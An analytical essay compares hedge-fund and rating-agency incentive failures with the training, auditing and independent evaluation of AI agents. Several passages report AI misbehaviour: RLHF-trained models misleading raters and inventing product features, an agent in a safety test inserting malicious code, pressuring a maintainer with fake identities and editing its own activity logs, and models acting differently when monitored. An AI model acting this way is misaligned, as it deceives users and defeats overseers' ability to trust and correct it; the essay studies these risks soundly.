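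This strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions, namely that investors see only the returns, that managers can sell options at a fair price, and that neither kind of manager minds risk. *Incentives in Hedge Funds* (Matsushima, 2010) showed that the result also requires no tax on capital gains. With a 20 per cent tax, the skilled manager gives up only $2.75 million by leaving $10 million in escrow. In a simple version that ignores other taxes and the cost of effort, a fee of $3 million would then attract the skilled manager and leave the imitator with an expected loss. *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) proposed another solution, a long-term contract whose payment dates change as results come in. In its model, impatient managers are more likely to take hidden tail risks.

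The most important assumption for a comparison with AI is that managers can leave without bearing most of the losses. Oz loses a job and perhaps a deposit, while the investors lose nearly everything. Noe and Young conclude that, when liability is limited this way, only severe personal penalties could distinguish talented managers from lucky ones. Under an incentive contract, an employer can at most dismiss the manager and withhold the bonus.

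### An agent that cannot leave

An AI system in training has no money to invest elsewhere and cannot resign. Its developer can subtract 150 points for a loss of 150, or 150,000 points if that works better. The escrow argument does not apply here because it depends on a skilled manager turning down the job. This advantage is limited to training, since the company that later runs the agent can still leave its customers with the losses.

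A developer can also run a system through many simulations. In 10,000 runs of 60 periods each, about 4,500 contain the loss of 150. The average result is about −31 per run, so a system that learns from average reward would learn to avoid the strategy. Ten independent runs would usually be enough to reveal the loss, since the chance that none of them contains it is about 1 in 400.

Simulation also makes it cheaper to encourage vigilance. Noe and Young describe a bank worth £1 billion that has a 1 per cent chance of collapse unless its risk manager is diligent, which costs the manager £10,000 worth of effort. The bank can observe only whether it has collapsed. A bonus of p for survival has to satisfy

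p − 10,000 ≥ 0.99p,

so it must be at least £1 million. The bonus has to be a hundred times the cost of the effort because a careless manager would also collect it 99 times out of 100. An AI developer doesn't have to pay this premium. The developer still has to tell a careful system from a careless one, and would need about 300 simulated runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the careless one fail at least once.

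### Losses that never occur in training

These advantages disappear if the simulator leaves out the loss. Let q be the probability of the loss in training and L the penalty for it. The average reward per period is

(1 − q) − qL.

If q is zero, the reward is 1 for every value of L, so no penalty can teach the system to avoid the loss. A language model may have learned about similar disasters from reading, but the penalty adds nothing to that knowledge.

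A smaller error in the simulator can cause the same problem. With a penalty of 150, the strategy breaks even when q is 1/151, or about 0.66 per cent. The true probability is 1 per cent, so if the simulator understates it by just over a third, the system will learn that a bad strategy is good. Running more simulations would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

The developer could raise the penalty to allow for such errors, but the system would then also avoid risks worth taking. For example, a strategy that earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 50 with probability 0.01 has an average gain of 0.49. If the developer multiplies all losses by ten, the strategy's average training reward becomes −4.01, and the system learns to avoid it. Foster and Young's escrow deposit had a similar drawback, since it drove away skilled managers along with the imitators.

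A loss can also be missing from training because the runs are too short. If each run lasts 60 periods, a loss that always arrives in period 90 will not appear in any of the 10,000 runs. Longer runs help only if the developer gives late rewards enough weight. Developers often multiply a reward that arrives t periods later by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. A loss of 150 that arrives after 120 periods then counts as 45 if γ is 0.99, but as only 0.3 if γ is 0.95. With γ at 0.95, the system would accept that loss in exchange for a gain of 1 today. A developer who sets γ too low therefore gives the system the kind of impatience that the manager in Makarov and Plantin's model has by temperament.

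### Ratings before and after the outcome

The same timing problem affects language models that learn from people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, but people usually rate an answer before they know its consequences.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect on small models of that time. In one experiment, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests. After this training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that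 were correct barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 47.9 per cent of the programs, up from 29.6 per cent. The incorrect programs had become harder to read. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for passing the full set of tests, it became better at the task and misled people far less often.

Four months later, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RLHS* that raters see the consequences of advice before judging it. They trained a chatbot to advise shoppers, who had to choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper and rated the conversations, making about 10,000 comparisons for each task. It gave its ratings immediately in ordinary RLHF, but in the proposed alternative, hindsight simulation,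 it first learned whether the product met the shopper's needs.

As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, its satisfaction scores rose but the real value of its advice fell. For example, it learned to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. The version trained with hindsight said that none of the three televisions had it. Liang and colleagues then tested both versions with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They scored an unsuitable purchase as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's.

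| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (%) | 64 | 23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference and might have picked the worse chatbot. Liang and colleagues explain that the chatbot can change what a shopper expects of a television but not the television itself, so exaggerating helps it less when the shopper gives a rating after the outcome. They argue that this holds even if the outcome is an AI model's imperfect prediction, as long as the prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper.

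The experiment is good evidence about hidden losses that are common, but much weaker evidence about rare ones. The simulator's product list already included whether a television had 8K resolution, and a real buyer would find out soon after unpacking it. A simulator that contained no market crash could not show one to a rater, however long the rater waited. Liang and colleagues also accept that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of advice in complex, multi-stage processes. Developers could instead use the real outcome, as in a 2021 story by Christiano in which they penalise fraud that comes to light later, but they would have to wait until the loss appeared.

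### The upkeep of AI-written software

Software is a real example of a long delay between reward and loss. A company can test on the day of delivery whether a program works, but may need years to find out how much it costs to maintain. Programmers use the term *technical debt* for shortcuts that save time now and make later changes harder. Whoever writes the code gets credit when the company accepts it, even if the shortcuts make more work for the people who maintain it later.

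Several recent studies found signs of technical debt in AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined 302,600 AI-written changes from 6,299 GitHub repositories. It identified flaws the changes had introduced, checked whether they remained in the latest version, and concluded that AI coding assistants have hidden maintenance costs. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) attributes the decline in productivity to the extra work of reviewing and redoing contributions. It suggests that AI makes code so easy to produce that programmers may give less thought to whether it is readable or suits the existing design.

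*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) examines programs that people build almost entirely by giving instructions to an AI. These programs looked complete but often lacked a coherent structure, and they became more inconsistent as the AI regenerated parts of them. The risk of these problems was lower when programmers used AI for isolated features.

There are also reasons to doubt that AI-written code is harder to maintain than human-written code. One study reviewed in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) found maintenance problems in both, so a count of flaws in AI-written code means little without the same count for human-written code. The review also found that researchers mostly judged maintainability with automatic checkers, whose warnings about suspicious patterns in the code are a proxy for the work people later have to do. Researchers seldom measured that work itself.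 In September 2026, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) still described the long-term effects as insufficiently understood. Two months later, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) relied on asking software professionals about their everyday experience. Their answers can show what kinds of trouble occur but are a poor guide to the total cost.

The evidence suggests that AI-written code can carry delayed costs that a test on delivery misses, but nobody has shown how large these costs are over a program's life. Unlike the loss in a hedge fund, technical debt usually makes work a little slower month after month, so a company that records time spent on repairs has a chance to notice it early. Foster and Young (2008) argued in *The Not-So-Real-McCoy* that far greater transparency was the only solution to imitation in hedge funds. A company that owns its code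 already has this kind of access, because it can inspect the code and the history of every change, although someone still has to read the code and understand it.

Developers would find it harder to use these costs in training. If code written in 2026 becomes expensive to change in 2029, the developer will probably have replaced the model that wrote it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* adds that AI-generated software often has no record of the instructions and model version used to produce it, so the developer may not know which system made the mistake. The model then goes unpenalized, as Oz did, even though it can't choose to leave.

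Simulated hindsight could shorten the wait. A developer could give finished code to other AI agents, ask them to make a series of changes, and reward the original model according to how little work the changes took. This would be easier than simulating a financial crash, because software changes often and a developer can copy typical changes from old projects. The test would still miss a requirement that nobody had thought of, such as a new law that forces a company to overhaul how it stores customer data.

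## Strategies that evaluators cannot understand

A company that owns its software can inspect every line, but that helps only if someone can understand the code. Investors have often failed to understand where their returns came from. Sometimes the manager lied about the strategy, and sometimes the documents disclosed everything but were too complex to check. An AI's strategy may also depend on concepts the evaluator doesn't have.

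Bernard Madoff's fund is the best-known case of deception. Madoff told clients that he bought shares in large American companies and used options to limit the risk, and their statements showed steady gains for years. In fact he used some clients' deposits to pay other clients' withdrawals, until the scheme collapsed in December 2008. The fraud was not hard to understand, and a regulator who had asked the clearing house to confirm the trades would have learned that they did not exist. Brunnermeier also mentions Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale in 2008 and Kweku Adoboli at UBS in 2011, who, like Leeson, used deception to exceed their mandates.

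AI agents can falsify records too. Brunnermeier describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, in which agents had internet access and their developers' cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, invented identities to pressure its maintainer, and edited its own earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The remedy, much as for Madoff, is a record that the agent cannot edit.

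### Bad assets in plain view

Honest records do not always protect a buyer. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge, 2012) showed that a bank could hide bad assets among CDOs even if buyers saw the contents of every CDO and used the right model of risk.

The argument relies, as cryptography does, on the fact that some problems are much easier to create than to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 with pencil and paper, but finding those two factors from their product, 39,888,977, takes far longer.

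In the model, a bank sorts its assets into classes, such as loans to borrowers in one region with similar credit scores. An asset from a good class has a 50% chance of default. A few classes are "lemons", whose assets always default, and only the bank knows which ones they are. The bank divides the assets among many CDOs, taking each CDO's assets from different classes. A CDO pays a fixed sum unless more than a set number of its assets default, in which case it pays nothing.

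Suppose there are 1,000 CDOs with 400 assets each, and a CDO fails if more than 230 of its assets default. With no lemons, a CDO averages 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 10, so about one of the 1,000 fails. Now suppose 1 per cent of the assets are lemons. If the bank assigns assets at random, each CDO gets about four lemons and about two CDOs fail. If the bank instead puts 80 lemons into each of 50 CDOs and none into the others, about 44 fail, although the bank has sold the same assets. Arora and colleagues call such a group of CDOs a "boobytrap".

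A buyer with a computer could find this trap by comparing pairs of CDOs. If the assets come from 40,000 classes of ten assets each, two ordinary CDOs have about four classes in common, while two from the trap have about nineteen. A more careful bank would set a less concentrated trap in a larger portfolio, so that no pair of CDOs shared an unusual number of classes. The buyer would then have to search for a suspicious group, and even in the small example there are more than 10⁹⁷⁰ ways to choose 400 lemon classes from 40,000.

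With unlimited computing power, the buyer could check every group and refuse to buy from a bank that had set a trap. Arora and colleagues calculate what real buyers lose because they cannot do this. Let N be the number of classes, M the number of CDOs and D the number of assets in each, and suppose that buyers expect n lemon classes on average. If the bank sells its assets directly, the buyers' uncertainty about lemons costs n, in units where a good class would pay 1 if none of its assets defaulted. Leaving out constants, random pooling changes this cost to

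nN/(M√D),

while a trap that buyers cannot detect changes it to

n√(N/M).

When there are 25 times as many classes as CDOs and each CDO holds 10,000 assets, honest pooling cuts the cost to a quarter of n, while a trap raises it to five times n. These are large portfolios, but Arora and colleagues expect most of the effects to be significant once the numbers reach the thousands.

The cost can exceed the value of the lemons because a single default beyond a threshold wipes out a CDO's whole payment. Mortgage CDOs did not usually work that way. In a CDO with slices, each further default reduces the payment only by its own share, so the cost cannot exceed n. A trap still makes the cost larger than it would be under honest pooling.

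There is no evidence that any bank set such a trap. Arora and colleagues concede that their theory would be hard to test, because firms' derivative trades left no public record and, in some versions of the model, a buyer cannot prove tampering even after the losses. The closest real case involved simple concealment. According to a shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2010 that Goldman Sachs had worked with the short-seller Paulson to pick particularly bad mortgages for a derivative named Abacus. Two European banks that bought parts of it lost almost $1 billion within months. They did not know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages, so disclosure would have helped them.

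An AI agent that assembles loan portfolios could also exploit the fact that building a portfolio is easier than checking one. It would need information that buyers lack and a reason to use it. A sales target might be enough, since an agent rewarded for the price of its CDOs could learn to group bad assets in ways the rating tests do not detect. One easy defence is a public lottery that assigns the assets to CDOs after the seller has listed them, so the seller cannot choose how they are grouped. Arora and colleagues also describe tamperproof derivatives for their simple setting. Both defences require the buyer to know which step the seller could abuse.

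### The hardness assumption and the algorithms of 2026

The theory relies on an unproved claim, the *densest subgraph assumption*. It concerns a diagram with a dot for every CDO and every class, and a line wherever a CDO contains an asset from a class. Random pooling gives a random pattern of lines, and a boobytrap appears as a group of dots with unusually many lines between them. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can distinguish a random diagram from one with such a group planted in it. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the diagram's size.

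The planted group must also be sparse enough to stay hidden. If the trap has m CDOs with d extra lemons in each, and there are 2n lemon classes, (md²/n)² must be much smaller than MD²/N. In the example with 50 boobytrapped CDOs, the first quantity is 2.56 million and the second is only 4,000, so a computer could find the trap. Arora and colleagues chose almost the strongest form of the assumption consistent with the algorithms known at the time, and they accept that better algorithms would reduce the losses they calculate.

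In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a more famous assumption of this type, the exponential time hypothesis. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem about logical formulas, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm works on 3-SAT and its close relatives but brings no improvement on other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman. The algorithm is also still far too slow to count as fast in the sense that matters here. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) notes that the hypothesis was about the worst case, whereas the densest subgraph assumption is about typical random diagrams. The refutation therefore does not show buyers how to find a boobytrap.

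That same month, however, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*. This result also concerns only the hardest cases, so it doesn't prove the densest subgraph assumption either. Buyers should probably be less sure of any unproved hardness assumption than they were a year ago. But they would gain if the densest subgraph assumption failed, because a fast algorithm would let them check what they buy.

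### Concepts that the evaluator lacks

A buyer of boobytrapped CDOs knows what a lemon is but can't tell where the lemons are. Brunnermeier is concerned with a deeper problem, in which the evaluator lacks the concepts to describe what the other party is doing.

In this argument, a person understands something, for a given question, if learning more correct detail about how it works would not change their answer. Suppose a baker orders flour using the rule that Saturday sales are twice those of a weekday. Knowing why each customer comes on a Saturday would hardly change the order, so the baker understands sales well enough for that purpose. The same rule may be useless for predicting what happens if the price doubles.

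In symbols, let a(M, i) be the answer from a model M under a change of circumstances i, and let ε be the largest error that doesn't matter. The model gives understanding if

|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

for every correct and more detailed model M′ and every change i that the question covers. One M′ that overturns the answer is enough to show that understanding was missing, but no amount of checking can prove that it is present.

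Brunnermeier uses the term *asymmetric understanding* for a relation in which one party understands how the other will respond, but the other's best model of the first party is systematically wrong.

Brunnermeier's main example is the second game of the March 2016 Go match between AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, and the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake, but the program's evaluation of the position was correct, and the move helped it win. This asymmetry in understanding disappeared once commentators had worked out the logic of the move, but it had lasted long enough to affect the result. A bank is in a similar position to Lee if its supervisor understands a trade only after the loss.

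People can safely use some things without knowing how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody had a good explanation of how it worked until 1971, and that explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. In Brunnermeier's view, clinical observation and statistics had been enough because aspirin's effects are stable and because a drug does not adapt to its users, plan, or invent evidence about itself. An unexplained mechanism is therefore not dangerous by itself. A system that behaves erratically also does not meet the definition of asymmetric understanding, because it understands nothing.

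An AI agent that orders stock by the same rule every month is fairly similar to aspirin, in that its owner can learn from its record without knowing how it works, but an agent that changes its behaviour during tests is not. AI agents are also less reliably stable than drugs. Aspirin is the same compound it was in 1899, but a company that rents an AI model may get a new version within months, and the old version's record is then only indirect evidence about the new one.

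Mathematicians met a milder form of the problem in 2026. A computer had checked OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but Aaronson reported the day after its release that apparently no human had understood it yet. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, wrote that most of the papers OpenAI released were hard to read even for experts. A colleague then asked Anthropic's Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one. People can rely on work they don't understand if a machine can check it, and a second AI system can sometimes rewrite it more clearly. But machines can seldom check business strategies; no program can confirm, for example, that a bank's loans will survive the next recession.

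### Audits and self-reports

Brunnermeier argues that the usual remedies for hidden behaviour work less well on AI agents than on people. A bank that suspects a loan officer of laziness can review a sample of files. The files are informative because the reviewer shares the officer's idea of a good loan. With an AI agent, the decision rule itself is hidden, and a reviewer who cannot follow it may not be able to interpret the files. Requiring a person to approve large transactions has the same weakness. It gives the firm someone to hold liable, but a person who cannot understand a transaction approves it blindly.

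In standard economic theory, an employer can design a contract under which people gain nothing by lying about themselves. For example, a firm can let sales staff choose between a salary and a commission, and those who expect to sell a lot will choose the commission. Brunnermeier sees no equivalent for an AI agent, whose explanation of a decision comes from the same process that nobody understands. Many models now write out their reasoning step by step, which can expose a mistaken assumption. But the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer, so evaluators have to test whether it does, for instance by changing the inputs.

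Testing also has limits. In experiments, some models behaved differently when they had signs that someone was monitoring them, and some denied what they had done. Researchers designed these experiments to provoke such behaviour, and Brunnermeier accepts that the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

The argument is stronger against audits of reasons than against audits of results. Nobody needed to know how GPT-6 Astra works to detect its circular trades in the coffee market. Humans, too, often invent their explanations after the fact. Brunnermeier also observes that language models can anticipate people because they learned from human writing. The same training presumably gives them many human concepts, so an agent built on a language model may be easier to follow than AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned Go without studying any human games.

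Auditing a strategy's results fails to detect hidden tail risk, so an auditor has to ask why the strategy makes money and get an answer they can assess. In the crash insurance example, the answer is simple enough for any competent auditor to understand. Brunnermeier gives no example of a real trading system whose profits depended on concepts that experts could not understand.

### An ordinary agency problem?

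In response to Christiano's *What failure looks like*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that fears of this kind describe an ordinary agency problem and greatly overstate its severity. Economists measure such problems partly by the *agency rent*, the extra amount an agent receives, above the minimum needed to get the job done, because the employer cannot see everything. In Noe and Young's example, the risk manager's rent was £990,000, a large sum for the manager but only about 0.1 per cent of the bank's value. Hanson read Christiano's scenario as one in which rents grow so large that people end up worse off than before, and he saw nothing in the extensive research on agency to suggest rents on that scale.

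After putting this argument to Christiano and several economists, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that it misses the main dangers. Christiano told them that the scenario needs only ordinary rents. People could be richer in absolute terms, and the serious harm would come later, if AI systems used the wealth and influence they had gained against people in a conflict. Agency theory provides estimates of how much an agent can extract, but it doesn't cover what the agent does with those gains.

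Their other main objection is that nearly all the models assume the employer knows every action the agent could take and is unsure only which one it took. The accidents that worry AI researchers start with an action the employer has not thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write down a model of this. Suppose someone rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide and doesn't know of a chemical reaction that would do it while killing everyone. The agent could then earn the reward by setting off that reaction. Garrett thinks economists have given such models little attention perhaps because the conclusion follows so directly, and that this lack of attention is no evidence that such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

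Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. They noted that small changes in assumptions often alter the results of agency models, so findings about human employees may not carry over to AI. They still saw some use in the theory. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring should raise the rents of AI agents. Competition should lower them, because a developer can copy a good AI worker far more easily than a firm can train a good human one.

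Experience in finance supports the reply on one point, since even human agents can cause losses much larger than the rent they collect. Leeson's bonuses were tiny compared with the losses that ruined Barings, and the CDO managers' fees were much smaller than the losses on what they bought. Hanson's argument is better suited to work like the vending business, where the owner knows roughly everything the agent can do and the agent can lose no more than the stock and the cash. If the agent can borrow or write insurance, the possible loss has no such limit, and an action the owner has overlooked can do much more damage.

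### Examining a copy

Besides running an AI agent through repeated simulations, a company can give it the same case twice with one fact changed. For example, a bank that suspects its loan agent of discriminating by age can resubmit a file with only the date of birth changed. A human loan officer would notice the repetition, but the bank can use a fresh copy of the agent with no memory of the first file.

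Such trials can reveal a decision rule that nobody can read. Brunnermeier's trading system, which learned to hold long-term bonds while interest rates fell, would look skilful on its training data. Someone who tested it on an invented decade of rising rates would see it keep the bonds and lose money. But the tester must first think of trying rising rates, and an agent's situation can vary in more ways than anyone can test. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a customer make more than a billion combinations.

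Random testing works poorly for very rare failures. If an agent fails on one input in a million, a tester needs about three million random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail at least once. If a company uses the agent for ten million decisions, it should expect about ten failures.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability of such a failure without finding an input that causes it. Suppose a second program, C, returns 1 if an action of the model M would be catastrophic and 0 if not. The aim is to estimate

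P[C(M(x)) = 1]

for inputs x from some broad distribution. Instead of waiting for a catastrophe, researchers look inside the network for conditions that would have to occur together to cause one. If a catastrophe requires twenty features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred, the estimate is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No amount of random testing could measure a number that small.

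Multiplying the probabilities works only if the features are independent. If a single cause activates all twenty together, the true probability is one in a hundred. The rating agencies made a similar mistake when they treated BBB mortgage slices as almost independent. One of the Center's methods partly avoids this mistake by tracking the averages and correlations of the network's internal values from layer to layer. But the method approximates those values with bell curves, which can fit typical inputs well but extreme ones badly.

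If methods like this become reliable, they could help detect an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Such an agent would sometimes mistake a test for real use. Even if the mistake were too rare for any tester to observe, an estimate of its probability could still distinguish the agent from an honest one. The Alignment Research Center reports that in its research so far, its methods have not beaten importance sampling, an older technique that samples suspicious inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling. It also doesn't yet know how to build the detector C.

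Estimates of this kind depend on finding meaningful features inside a network. The simplest candidates are its neurons, small units that each compute one number, but researchers had generally thought that each neuron mixes several unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimated that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative values are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

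Bank supervisors could never inspect a trader's thoughts in this way, so even a partial view gives AI evaluators an advantage over them. The advantage is limited because a strategy can involve thousands of neurons, and someone who knows what each one responds to may still not know why the agent bought a particular bond. Similarly, a buyer could see every asset in a CDO and still miss the boobytrap. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the newest models are becoming harder to oversee and that no other method can yet fully replace reading the reasoning they write out.

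These tools are also available mainly to developers. A company that rents a model over the internet can run it on invented cases, but it usually cannot look at the model's neurons or stop the developer from replacing the model. It has to rely on the seller for information about what is happening inside.

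## Evaluators who depend on those they judge

A company that rents an AI model can ask an outside evaluator to check the seller's claims, but the check is worth less if the evaluator depends on the seller. An evaluator who relies on the seller's fees may hesitate to write an unfavorable report. One who sees only the files the seller provides can be honest and still miss what the other files contain. An evaluator who thinks the way the seller does will make the same mistakes, even if they are financially independent and can see every file.

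Evaluators can depend on those they judge for money, for information or for a way of thinking, and each kind of dependence needs a different remedy. Paying auditors from a public fund does not give them access to more files, and access does not help if they misread what they find.

The effect of money is the easiest to write down. Suppose an evaluator can pass a bad product and keep the client, whose future business is worth V. With probability p someone later exposes the false report, and the evaluator loses R in fines and reputation. Lying pays when

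V > pR.

If future business is worth $5 million to an evaluator and exposure would cost it $100 million, lying is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 5 per cent. A hidden tail risk keeps that chance low, because the bad product performs well for years.

### How the rating agencies depended on the banks

The agencies that rated mortgage securities before 2008 depended on the banks that assembled them. The bank chose the agency, paid its fee, and could go to a competitor if it disliked the rating. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, Moody's earned $199 million from rating structured products in 2000, a third of its revenue, and $887 million in 2006, or 44 per cent. Richard Michalek, a former vice president at Moody's, told the commission that the threat of losing business had tilted the agency towards being "a captive facilitator of risk transfer".

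Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's gave its AAA grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. In early 2010 only six private companies in the United States held that grade. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Downgraded bonds do not necessarily default, and Ospina and Uhlig found that AAA bonds made directly from home loans lost little on average. But a grade that lasts less than two years is of little use to a buyer who chose the bond for its grade.

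None of this proves that fees caused the generous ratings. Better evidence comes from the 1970s, when Moody's was already charging bond issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's ratings were higher until 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began to charge issuers. Standard & Poor's ratings then rose, and the difference disappeared.

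The agencies also took their information from the banks, and did not check the loan files themselves. Clayton Holdings, a firm that banks hired to examine the home loans they were buying, reviewed about 911,000 loans between January 2006 and June 2007. According to the commission, 28 per cent failed to meet the lenders' guidelines, and the banks accepted 39 per cent of those anyway, or about 11 per cent of all the loans Clayton reviewed. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, told the commission that the firm had offered such findings to the rating agencies. He said the agencies saw the value of the information, but that any agency that used it would have lost market share. Their need for the banks' business gave them a reason not to look for better data.

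Agencies and banks also thought alike about house prices. One of Moody's mortgage models ran each pool of loans through 1,250 economic scenarios and gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall in prices. Moody's had no model for the combined risks of subprime loans until late 2006, by which time it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. Banks could obtain the agencies' models and adjust a security until it just passed, so they could design the securities they sold around any mistake in a model.

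Even so, the agencies' models were stricter than their ratings. Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that the AAA slices deserved BBB on average. The agency they studied often made the AAA slice larger than its own model allowed, and enlarged it most for the CDOs that had done worst in the model. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later had the most severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the factors that might have justified them. Pressure from clients would produce this pattern, although the pattern does not prove that anyone gave in to them.

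### Who pays for AI evaluation

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not exist yet.

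Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its staff use the tool every day, so unlike the rating agency Moody's, which did not bear the losses on the bonds it rated, Accenture has its own reasons to want the truth about what it evaluates. But it also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, and a damning report on a leading model could cost it sales.

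METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, takes no cash from AI companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is still not independent. METR accepts free use of the companies' models for research. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, which got the money from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

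The funding link is indirect, and Gyges gives no example of a finding that METR softened. The power to end access is a more serious problem. METR cannot do this work without access, so V can be large for METR even without any payment.

METR has still criticised Anthropic in public. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions about catastrophic risk in October and November, again with criticisms. This record of agreement cannot settle the dispute, because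 an honest evaluator would agree if the risk was low and a timid one might agree whatever the risk.

### What evaluators may see and publish

The October review examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it, and did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

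The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring. Investors in 2006 were in a similar position with Clayton's findings, except that nobody outside the industry had seen the findings and could tell investors whether they were favorable.

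Anthropic has since offered better terms. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that independence requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the details. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic gives up its veto and can demand cuts only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

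Giving evaluators more access does not always mean the public learns more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

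One difference between the private and public versions did become known. Anthropic's public August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, though it also said the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the speed-up had been 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

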